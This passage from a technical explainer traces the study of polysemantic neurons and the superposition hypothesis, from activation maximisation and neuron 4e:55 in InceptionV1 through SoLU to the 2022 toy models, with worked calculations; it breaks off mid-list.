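Activation maximisation, the standard visualisation technique, worked badly on neurons with several facets. It starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation, with some constraints to keep the image looking natural. For these neurons, the result was often a jumble, such as a pepper that was partly red and partly green.

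Nguyen and colleagues sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters by the activation vectors the images produced in a late layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started optimisation from the blurred result. This usually produced one facet at a time, such as a red pepper from one start and a green one from another. They had chosen the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures do not show that a neuron has ten facets.

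For each hidden neuron, they clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, while neurons in later layers had increasingly varied ones. Some neurons in the fully connected layers near the output did not seem to have a single meaning. One produced a picture that combined a turtle and a scuba diver, and its 15 strongest images also included whales and sharks.

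Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the neuron might be a "something underwater" neuron. Perhaps the clustering had failed to separate its facets, or the neuron really was a mixture that helped to recognise several classes. They tried two other methods, which trace a neuron's activation back to the pixels responsible, but these did not settle the question. The suggested label shows how easy it is to find a common theme after seeing the images.

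### Neuron 4e:55

No such theme seemed to fit 4e:55, which is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* showed it responding to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

The article's method was to generate several images for a neuron at once and reward them for being different from one another. The comparison used a table for each image, with one entry for every pair of neurons i and j in a layer:

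G_ij = the sum, over all positions in the image, of (activation of i) × (activation of j).

Two images with similar tables have similar textures and shapes, so the optimisation searched for images that strongly activated the chosen neuron but whose tables differed from one another.

This can reveal a property that seemingly different triggers share. For neuron 143 in layer mixed4a, ordinary optimisation produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The more varied images included some without eyes, which suggested that the neuron mainly responds to fur. Its responses to photographs supported this, since it also responded to a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another neuron responded to many kinds of ball.

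The same procedure gave a different result for 4e:55, producing recognisable cats, foxes and cars. If the neuron responded to something cats and cars have in common, such as a shiny curved surface, the optimisation should have been able to produce that property alone. Olah and colleagues rejected a shared property because the images contained details such as a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars.

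Generated images and photographs compensate for each other's weaknesses. Cats and cars in photographs might share a background or colour that actually activates the neuron, whereas optimisation adds details to a generated image because they increase the activation. But *Feature Visualization* warns that rewarding variety can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, so researchers need photographs to confirm that real cats and cars activate the neuron. Together, the two kinds of image are strong evidence against any obvious shared property. They cannot rule out a property that people do not notice or have no name for, and Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that such interpretations can depend on the choice of dataset.

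The article concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks, but said that researchers had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions to study instead, or whether any directions were especially meaningful. A follow-up from March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, still used neurons to explain its method, but noted that the method would work with any basis.

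### Concepts spread over many neurons

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from concepts instead of neurons. They argued that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts needed to interpret a complex scene, so at least some concepts must involve combinations of neurons. To test this, they used the Broden images to find the best single neuron in AlexNet for each concept. They then trained a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer to recognise the same concept, and compared the two on new images.

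The weighted sum did at least as well as the best single neuron for most concepts. For marking where a concept appeared, this was true of 92 per cent of concepts in the first layer and 76 per cent in the fifth. For saying whether an image contained the concept, it was true of between 85 and 90 per cent in every layer. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects. In the fifth layer, performance at marking objects peaked with about 16 neurons, while colours needed about 128.

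Single neurons also served several concepts. In the marking task, about 15 per cent of first-layer neurons were the best choice for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing was unavoidable, because there were 682 concepts and only 64 neurons in that layer. Concepts that shared a neuron were often related. Neuron 66 in the fifth layer, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. These counts show that neurons and concepts don't match one to one, but not how many neurons respond to unrelated concepts, as 4e:55 does.

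Fong and Vedaldi treated the weights learned for each concept as a direction. Similar concepts had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 between "dog" and "cat" (1 would mean the same direction). Some overlap was inevitable because there were 682 concepts and only 256 neurons, but they took it as information about which concepts the network represents similarly rather than as a source of errors.

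### How many neurons are mixed

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to describe neurons more accurately by combining Broden's labels with AND, OR and NOT. They searched for the formula that best matched each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, adding one label at a time and keeping the ten best formulas at each step. The average IoU score rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. One neuron had seemed to detect bullrings, but its longer formula also included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, so "sports field" was a better description.

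They then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. A neuron whose labels seemed unrelated could still count as meaningful if the labelled objects shared a visual feature. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Some of the 31 per cent could also be responding to a shared feature that the inspectors missed.

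The figure also covers only each neuron's strongest 0.5 per cent of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided the whole range of activations into bands and found a formula for each. By this broader standard, about 85 per cent of 128 neurons were polysemantic, and the other 15 per cent responded to related concepts in every band. Weak activations often matched little more than a mixture of colours, so the higher figure does not mean that most neurons have several clear meanings like those of 4e:55.

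Even the best formulas score only 0.099 on average, so they leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) ranks such formulas among the most effective ways to describe mixed neurons, but says they capture the mixture only partially.

Language models contain mixed neurons too. In 2020, Mor Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that most automatic methods still give each neuron a single description. It examined one neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B and found that the pieces of text that activated the neuron fell into several well-separated groups.

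### Whether selective neurons matter

Even a neuron with a clear meaning may contribute little to the network's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by setting one neuron's activation to zero at a time and measuring how much the network's performance suffered. They compared the damage with the neuron's class selectivity:

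selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. A neuron active for only one class scores 1, and a neuron equally active for all classes scores 0.

Selective neurons were no more important than others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of that effect came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

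They also acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A CIFAR-10 neuron that detects fur, and is equally active for cats, dogs, deer and horses and silent for everything else, would have a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to cats and cars and to nothing else would score 0.8. Because the polysemantic neuron scores higher than the one with a single meaning, the experiment cannot show whether neurons with one meaning matter more than those with several.

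A reply the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), looked at accuracy on each class separately. Removing some neurons badly hurt accuracy on a few classes, and neurons were more specialised in this way than random directions, although the difference was small for overall accuracy. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22, between a neuron's selectivity and the largest loss of accuracy its removal caused on any one class.

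Removing single neurons is an imperfect test, since others may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) therefore penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the result as showing that networks do not need to learn class-selective neurons, and that learning them sometimes makes performance worse. This undermines class selectivity as a guide to how networks work, but a network could still rely on neurons that respond to fur, wheels or curves.

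Mu and Andreas found that the relationship between a neuron's interpretability and the model's accuracy depends on the task. Their scene classifier was more accurate on images that activated its more interpretable neurons, with a correlation of 0.31. A model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate when its more interpretable neurons were active, with a correlation of −0.60. The most interpretable neurons in that model followed crude rules, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

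### The origin of "polysemantic"

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* presented the neuron 4e:55 as an example of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas", but did not give such neurons a technical name. The earliest definition of "polysemantic" appears to be in the glossary of *Zoom In*, from March 2020. The word may be slightly older, because Olah had presented the essay's ideas in a 2019 keynote. Mu and Andreas used the term in June 2020 and credited earlier work with noticing such neurons. The term therefore most likely originated in Olah's group between late 2017 and early 2020.

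The glossary treats polysemantic features as a special case of multifaceted ones. Other multifaceted neurons also respond to several different cases, but those cases are related. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to dog heads facing in any direction. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, and the neuron responds to either.

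A neuron for cats and cars could combine two pathways in much the same way, so its incoming connections alone might not show which kind it is. It can help to consider what the later layers have to distinguish. They can recognise a dog without using the direction it faces, but a classifier with separate classes for cats and cars has to tell the two apart. If one neuron responds to both, the information that distinguishes them must come from other neurons.

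### Four early explanations

By 2020, researchers had four main interpretations of neurons with several triggers. The first treated the triggers as facets of one concept, as Nguyen and colleagues did with most of the neurons they studied. This fits the grocery store and dog head neurons, but nobody has found a property that the triggers of 4e:55 share.

Szegedy and colleagues took the more radical view that individual neurons have no special meaning. On this view, mixed neurons are unsurprising, since a neuron is just one direction among many. But it doesn't explain why a random rotation removes 80 per cent of the distinct concept detectors.

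Bau and colleagues thought in terms of entanglement, meaning that the network has learned separate factors but has not given each its own neuron. They found evidence for this in batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each neuron's activations. Accuracy was almost the same with the technique (50.5 per cent) as without it (50.0 per cent), but the network had significantly fewer concept detectors. They suspected that the rescaling made it easier for the axes to rotate during training. If so, the right rotation would recover the factors, as in the cat-and-car layer. Many researchers working on disentangled representations were already trying to train networks that kept such factors apart.

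Bau and colleagues also tested whether adding neurons would produce more concept detectors. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 neurons produced many more, but increasing it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few distinct concepts. They suggested that the network had reached a limit on how well it could separate concepts, or that further concepts would not have helped with the task. The initial increase fits the idea that neurons had been in short supply, but it could also have occurred simply because more neurons mean more chances for one of them to match a label.

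Olah and colleagues saw polysemantic neurons mainly as a practical obstacle. They wanted to understand networks by reading the weights between neurons, and a weight is hard to interpret if the neurons at either end have several meanings. If both have five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one whose neurons each had a single meaning or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. They also proposed a cause, after noticing that InceptionV1 had a car neuron in one layer and spread the same feature over dog neurons in the next.

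## The superposition hypothesis, from a car detector in 2020 to language models in 2022

The car neuron that led Olah and colleagues to the idea of superposition is in mixed4c, one of the later layers of InceptionV1. Its weights are easy to interpret. Wheels excite it in the lower part of the image patch it covers, and windows excite it in the upper part. The next layer spreads the car signal across a number of neurons that mostly detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car neuron.

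Olah and colleagues inferred that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", which amounts to saying that mixing features helps the network with its task. InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars in layer mixed4c and mixes cars with dogs only after that, so the mixing can't come from a failure to learn to detect them separately. They suggested that mixing saves neurons for more important uses. InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, so it has many dog neurons that could also carry a car signal.

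### Recovering the car

A small example shows how a later layer could still tell cars from dogs. Suppose that four neurons each detect one kind of dog, and that a car activates all four at half strength. The car's direction is then (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length one, and the layer holds five features in four dimensions. The next layer takes a reading along each of the five directions, subtracts ½, applies a ReLU and doubles the result:

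| Image contains | The four neurons | Dog readouts | Car readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A car | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| A car and dog 1 | 1½, ½, ½, ½ | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Dogs 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

A single dog or a single car comes out correctly. When a car and a dog occur together, both come out at twice their proper strength, and when two kinds of dog occur together, they produce a car that isn't there. Olah and colleagues required only that cars and dogs not occur together, but this example also requires that different kinds of dog not occur together.

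Spreading the car across more neurons reduces the interference from dogs. With 100 dog neurons instead of four, a car would add only 0.1 to each. Two dogs would then give a reading of 0.2 along the car's direction, before any subtraction, instead of the 1 they gave with four neurons.

### How many directions fit

More generally, as mentioned in the first section, high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many almost perpendicular directions. Lecture notes from Princeton University (2016) give the example of directions that must all be between 88 and 92 degrees apart. A plane has room for two such directions and ordinary space for three, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits the discovery to Kainen and Kůrková in 1993.

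Exponential growth alone doesn't determine how many directions fit in a layer of a particular size, and the standard theorems are surprisingly little help. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) applies one of the best known, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to a space of 768 dimensions. Even with overlaps of up to a third allowed, the lemma guarantees only 13 directions, although the space contains 768 perpendicular ones.

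Computer searches did much better. In 512 dimensions, the width of the language model T5-small, Luisto found 5,000 directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.09, and 8,000 with a largest overlap of about 0.10. That is roughly 10 to 16 directions per dimension, and better arrangements may exist.

Far more directions fit with little overlap at the width of a big language model. A LessWrong post from 2026, *how much superposition is there*, calculates the average overlap between each direction in a random set and its closest neighbour. This overlap is smaller for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions than for 100,000 in 768 dimensions. The post also argues that careful arrangement can hardly improve on random placement, but Luisto's results suggest otherwise for smaller spaces. The post gives an average of 0.14 for 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, while Luisto arranged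 8,000 in the same space with no overlap above 0.083. Having half as many directions would explain only a little of that difference.

These figures describe how many directions fit in a layer, not how many features can be active at once. If eleven active features each overlap with an inactive twelfth by 0.09, all with the same sign, the overlaps add up to a false reading for the twelfth that is about as strong as a real one.

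### Twenty-five connections in one weight

Olah and colleagues cared about mixed neurons because, when two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A single weight can't be positive for "wheel excites car" and negative for "whisker inhibits car" at the same time, so the network has to get such differences from its other weights.

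The cat-and-car layer from the first section shows how a single weight can mislead. In that layer, neuron 1 is (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 is (a − b)/√2, where *a* is the strength of "cat" and *b* the strength of "car". Suppose a pet neuron in the next layer receives input from both, each with a weight of 1. The car terms cancel and its total input is √2·a, so cars have no effect on it. But neuron 1 responds to cars as much as to cats, so someone who looked only at the weight from neuron 1 would conclude that cars excite the pet neuron.

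Knowing the feature directions would solve this problem. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines the connection between two directions as a sum of the weights between all pairs of neurons, each scaled by how much the two neurons contribute to the two directions. For "car" and the pet neuron, the sum is (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, which is correct. The same formula would work for features in superposition, although interference would add small false connections. The difficulty is finding the directions, because the architecture does not identify them as it does the neurons.

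### How much one circuit can show

The car circuit is good evidence that a network can take a feature with its own neuron and spread it over neurons that also represent other features, but much weaker evidence that the layer has too few neurons. A layer with enough neurons for all its features could spread them in the same way, as the cat-and-car layer does. Ruling this out would require showing that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Zoom In* does not count the features, and it does not measure how often cars and dogs appear together in the training images or how accurately later layers recover the car.

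Olah and colleagues called their main claims deliberately speculative and said that they had only begun to understand one vision model. They found curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks, but they described this evidence as anecdotal, and it concerned the features themselves rather than how networks pack them together.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. These are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. One neuron in layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The sparse autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton pushed the autoencoder harder to use few directions at a time, the feature that responded to both shrank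 and the other two grew, so the mixed feature was probably a flaw in the method. Gorton also found features for curve orientations that no single neuron covered.

So some features in InceptionV1 are spread over several neurons, including neurons that had looked meaningless. But Gorton gives examples from the first five layers, not a systematic test, and the car circuit is deeper in the network. The autoencoder for mixed3b also had eight directions per neuron, so the number of directions can't show how many features the network represents.

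### Language models without their MLP layers

Researchers could often work around polysemantic neurons in a vision network with many readable ones. They had fewer ways to do this in language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues began with very small transformers and left out the MLP layers, partly because they had made little progress in understanding those layers. The remaining layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's.

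Leaving out the MLP layers makes the mathematics much simpler. If one fixes how much each head attends to each token, the remaining steps are linear. The model then expands into a sum of separate paths, just as (1 + a)(1 + b) expands into 1 + a + b + ab. Each path leads from an input token to a prediction, so researchers can read it without knowing what the numbers in between represent.

A model with no attention layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also learn rules that involve an earlier token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely.

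The weights also explained some mistakes. A head stores such a rule in two parts, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines what it predicts. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Models with two attention layers learned a more general procedure, which Elhage and colleagues traced to "induction heads". A head in the first layer marks each position with the token that came before it. A head in the second layer attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. If "D" was followed by "urs" earlier in a text about the Dursleys, the model predicts "urs" when "D" appears again. The heads did the same on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the usual statistics of language can't predict the next token.

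None of this works for an MLP layer, because its nonlinear activation function prevents the expansion. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, so one can't treat two inputs to a neuron separately and add up the results. Transformers of the time often used GeLU, a smoother version of ReLU, which causes the same problem. The only clear way forward was to find out what the neurons represent, as the work on InceptionV1 had done.

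MLP neurons seemed promising to interpret because they have a privileged basis, there are four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass them through the stream. But Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about these neurons. The exceptions were neurons about 5 per cent of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes neurons in the first MLP layer as often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to how rarely features for particular words and phrases occur.

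MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than a third of a normal model. In *Zoom In*, mixed neurons were a complication in a mostly readable network, but two years later they were the main reason most of a language model was unreadable. In a February 2023 note, Chris Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the biggest weakness of the 2021 paper.

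The residual stream gave Elhage and colleagues another reason to suspect superposition. Halfway through a transformer with 50 layers, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. That makes 100 neurons per dimension, and the later layers have another 100 per dimension that read from it. They concluded that the layers must somehow be communicating in superposition. The count is suggestive, but it doesn't give the number of features, because neurons that carry related information don't each need their own dimension.

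### An activation function that favours single neurons

Researchers can deal with superposition by training networks that have less of it, or by finding the hidden directions in a network that already has it. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried the first approach because they expected it to be easier. They credited Sanjeev Arora and colleagues with an earlier version of the superposition hypothesis, for words with several meanings. They also admitted that researchers favoured the hypothesis mainly because it seemed more natural than the alternatives, and that there was little evidence for it.

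By this point the hypothesis clearly implied that researchers looking for the right basis would fail, because no rotation can give every feature in superposition its own axis.

The new activation function, called SoLU, replaces the GeLU in the MLP layers. For neuron i, it is

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃) + …).

SoLU multiplies each xᵢ by its softmax value, which is much larger for larger inputs. These values sum to 1 across the neurons, so the neurons compete. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. Training should therefore tend to give features their own neurons.

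Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of language models, one with SoLU and one without, at sizes from 1 to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). The SoLU models also had an extra normalisation step, LayerNorm. At five of the sizes, the researchers picked 60 neurons at random from each model and rated how easy each was to interpret.

For each neuron, a rater looked at about 20 passages of text that strongly activated it, with the activations highlighted. The rater had one or two minutes to find a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. The raters were members of the team, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from.

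In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that seemed interpretable rose from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. With 60 neurons from each model, the largest model's increase amounts to about five neurons and could easily be chance, but an increase of around 25 points at four different sizes could not. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that a rater can't identify in two minutes, but they had not tested this.

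One of the three raters judged only about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons interpretable, while the other two judged about 40 per cent interpretable. All three judged about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable. The extra LayerNorm also seems to have helped on its own, because a 16-layer model with LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

The new models also let the team find neurons of kinds they had mostly failed to find before, especially in early layers:

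- In a one-layer model, a neuron responded to text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its output weights made more such text likelier and common English words less likely.
- Early layers of larger models had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.
- A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people.
- A neuron in a last layer responded to the token "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps to spell out "stragglers".

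The base64 neuron is the best supported of these, because in a one-layer model the weights directly show how a neuron affects the predictions. Elhage and colleagues said they were not very confident in their interpretations of most of the others.

### The price of SoLU and the return of mixed features

Without the extra LayerNorm, a SoLU model performed only about as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding LayerNorm nearly closed the gap, so that SoLU models of every size performed like ordinary models between 5 per cent smaller and 5 per cent larger. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at a trivia test, with no overall trend. Training took less than 1 per cent longer.

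The team had added LayerNorm in the hope of fixing the scale of the activations and making training easier. They came to suspect that it also undid part of what SoLU was for. In its basic form, LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, so it removes any difference in overall size. Here is what happens to a strong and a weak input that are each spread over two neurons out of four:

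| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1.96, 1.96, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After SoLU, the weak input is easy to overlook, but the next layer receives the same signal from both. A network can therefore spread a feature over many neurons at low strength, and LayerNorm will enlarge it whenever no stronger feature is present. The raters saw only the strongest activations before LayerNorm, so they would have missed such features.

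Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when the words describe parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand pieces of text by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. One would expect this if mixed features were passing through at low strength, but the sorting was informal, covered only one neuron, and was done by someone who knew which examples were which.

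They concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read while hiding others more deeply, but they still considered it an improvement. They also later lost confidence in the rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore better evidence about the neurons' strongest activations than about how many neurons are monosemantic.

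The more important result for the superposition hypothesis is that SoLU sharply reduced performance, which recovered once LayerNorm allowed features to spread across neurons again. If a layer had enough neurons for its features and had merely mixed them up, training could have given each feature its own neuron, and SoLU's penalty on spreading should have done little harm. Elhage and colleagues called this result the first real evidence for superposition over rival explanations, though they described it as circumstantial.

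The same results have other possible explanations. SoLU also weakens features that have their own neurons when several are active together, turning (4, 4, 4, 4) into (1, 1, 1, 1), so it could harm a network with no superposition. LayerNorm would repair some of that damage too, and it may have made training easier, as the team had originally hoped. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many features the layer represents, and nobody knows that number for a language model. When *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared three months later, Elhage and colleagues still knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network.

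## The 2022 toy models: when a network stores more features than it has dimensions

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem of counting unknown features by creating their own. They generated lists of random numbers, treated each position in a list as a feature, and trained very small networks to compress each list into fewer numbers and then restore it. Because they knew every feature in advance, they could tell from the weights which ones a network had stored and whether their directions overlapped.

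### Synthetic features and two small networks

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is active with probability p, and when active its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The list stands for the activations of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. The features are sparse, outnumber the small network's dimensions, and vary in importance. Elhage and colleagues assumed the same of features in real data.

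A matrix W turns the n features into m hidden numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, then reads each feature along its own direction. Two versions of the network differ only in the last step:

linear model: x′ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU model: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The bias b adds a constant to each readout. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ, so it gives the amount of feature j that leaks into the readout of feature i. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

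L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

One of the first experiments had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. However sparse the features were, the linear model stored the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by overlapping only the less important ones and eventually by overlapping all of them.

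The pattern is easiest to see with five features in a plane. When the features were dense, the two most important each had their own dimension. At p = 0.2, the four most important formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At p = 0.1, all five formed a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. It has two equally important features and one hidden dimension, so W is a pair of numbers.

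One option is to give the dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. The network then restores x₁ exactly and knows nothing about x₂, so the best it can do is always to answer with the mean of x₂. The expected squared error is the variance of x₂. Since x₂ is active with probability p, and a uniform number between 0 and 1 has mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3, the error is

E[x₂²] − E[x₂]² = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

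The other option is the antipodal code, W = [1, −1] with zero bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the two readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both readouts are exact. If both are active, each readout is off by the smaller of the two values. For example, if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the readouts are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3.

The smaller of two uniform numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t) and its mean square is

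∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

There are two such errors, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected error is 2 · p² · 1/6 = p²/3.

The antipodal code has the lower error when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and rearranging gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is about 0.0308 with the dedicated dimension and 0.0033 with the antipodal code, so the first is about nine times the second. At p = 0.01, it is about a hundred times. The crossover at p = ½ mentioned in the first section was for features of strength 0 or 1, with the lost feature read as zero. Small adjustments to the lengths and biases lower the antipodal error a little further, so a fully optimised network switches at a slightly higher p.

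Without the ReLU, the antipodal code has no advantage at any p. The first readout is then x₁ − x₂ plus a constant, so it is wrong whenever x₂ is active, even if x₁ is not. With the best bias, the total error is twice that of the dedicated dimension. Shrinking both directions to length 1/√2 halves the error, which only matches the dedicated dimension, and if one feature is more important, giving that feature the whole dimension is strictly better. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that for features of strength 0 or 1, the best linear readout of the antipodal code leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained at every p, while the unexplained share with the ReLU readout falls towards zero.

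### Feature benefit against interference

For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two competing parts. In the linear model it behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. The first sum is the feature benefit. It shrinks as each stored direction approaches length one. The second is the interference, which grows whenever two directions are not at right angles. Earlier work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues on linear networks implies that storing more features than dimensions never pays under this loss.

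For the ReLU model, the loss splits according to how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, most inputs have one active feature or none. With a single active feature of strength 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The ReLU in the second sum removes negative interference, so directions more than 90° apart add no error on these inputs. At most three directions in a plane can all be more than 90° apart, so a pentagon must have some positive interference. Each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two.

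A negative bias can cancel positive interference, but it also weakens the signal. Suppose the network lengthens the five directions so that ‖Wᵢ‖² = 1.45 and sets every bias to −0.45. A feature of strength 1 then gives a readout of 1, and its neighbours give 0. But a feature of strength 0.5 gives a readout of only about 0.28. Training produced a compromise, with slightly negative biases and directions slightly longer than 1.

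### The phase diagram

A network can give a feature its own dimension, make it share one, or not represent it at all. To map when each happens, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest.

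The resulting map has three regions. When features are dense, the more important one takes the dimension and the other is lost. When they are sparse, the two share it. The error formulas above predict roughly where the boundary lies. If one feature is r times as important as the other, the antipodal code costs (1 + r)p²/6, while dropping the less important feature costs p/3 − p²/4. Sharing therefore wins below

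p = 4/(5 + 2r).

This gives 0.57 for equal importance, 0.36 for a ratio of three and 0.16 for a ratio of ten. A very important feature keeps its own dimension until the features are quite sparse, because even rare errors in it add a lot to the loss.

Elhage and colleagues call the switch a phase change because the best solution jumps from one arrangement to another, as when water freezes. The jump happens where the loss of one arrangement drops below the loss of the other. They found similar boundaries for three features in two dimensions, although their theoretical calculation considered only dropped features and antipodal pairs, not the triangle.

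### Fractions of a dimension

With many equally important features, the arrangements turned out to be surprisingly regular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes j = i. They called this the feature's dimensionality. In an antipodal pair, each feature overlaps fully with itself and with its opposite, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so D = 2/5.

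Over a wide range of sparsity, the average stayed close to 1/2, because most features formed antipodal pairs. Individual features clustered at a few other values too:

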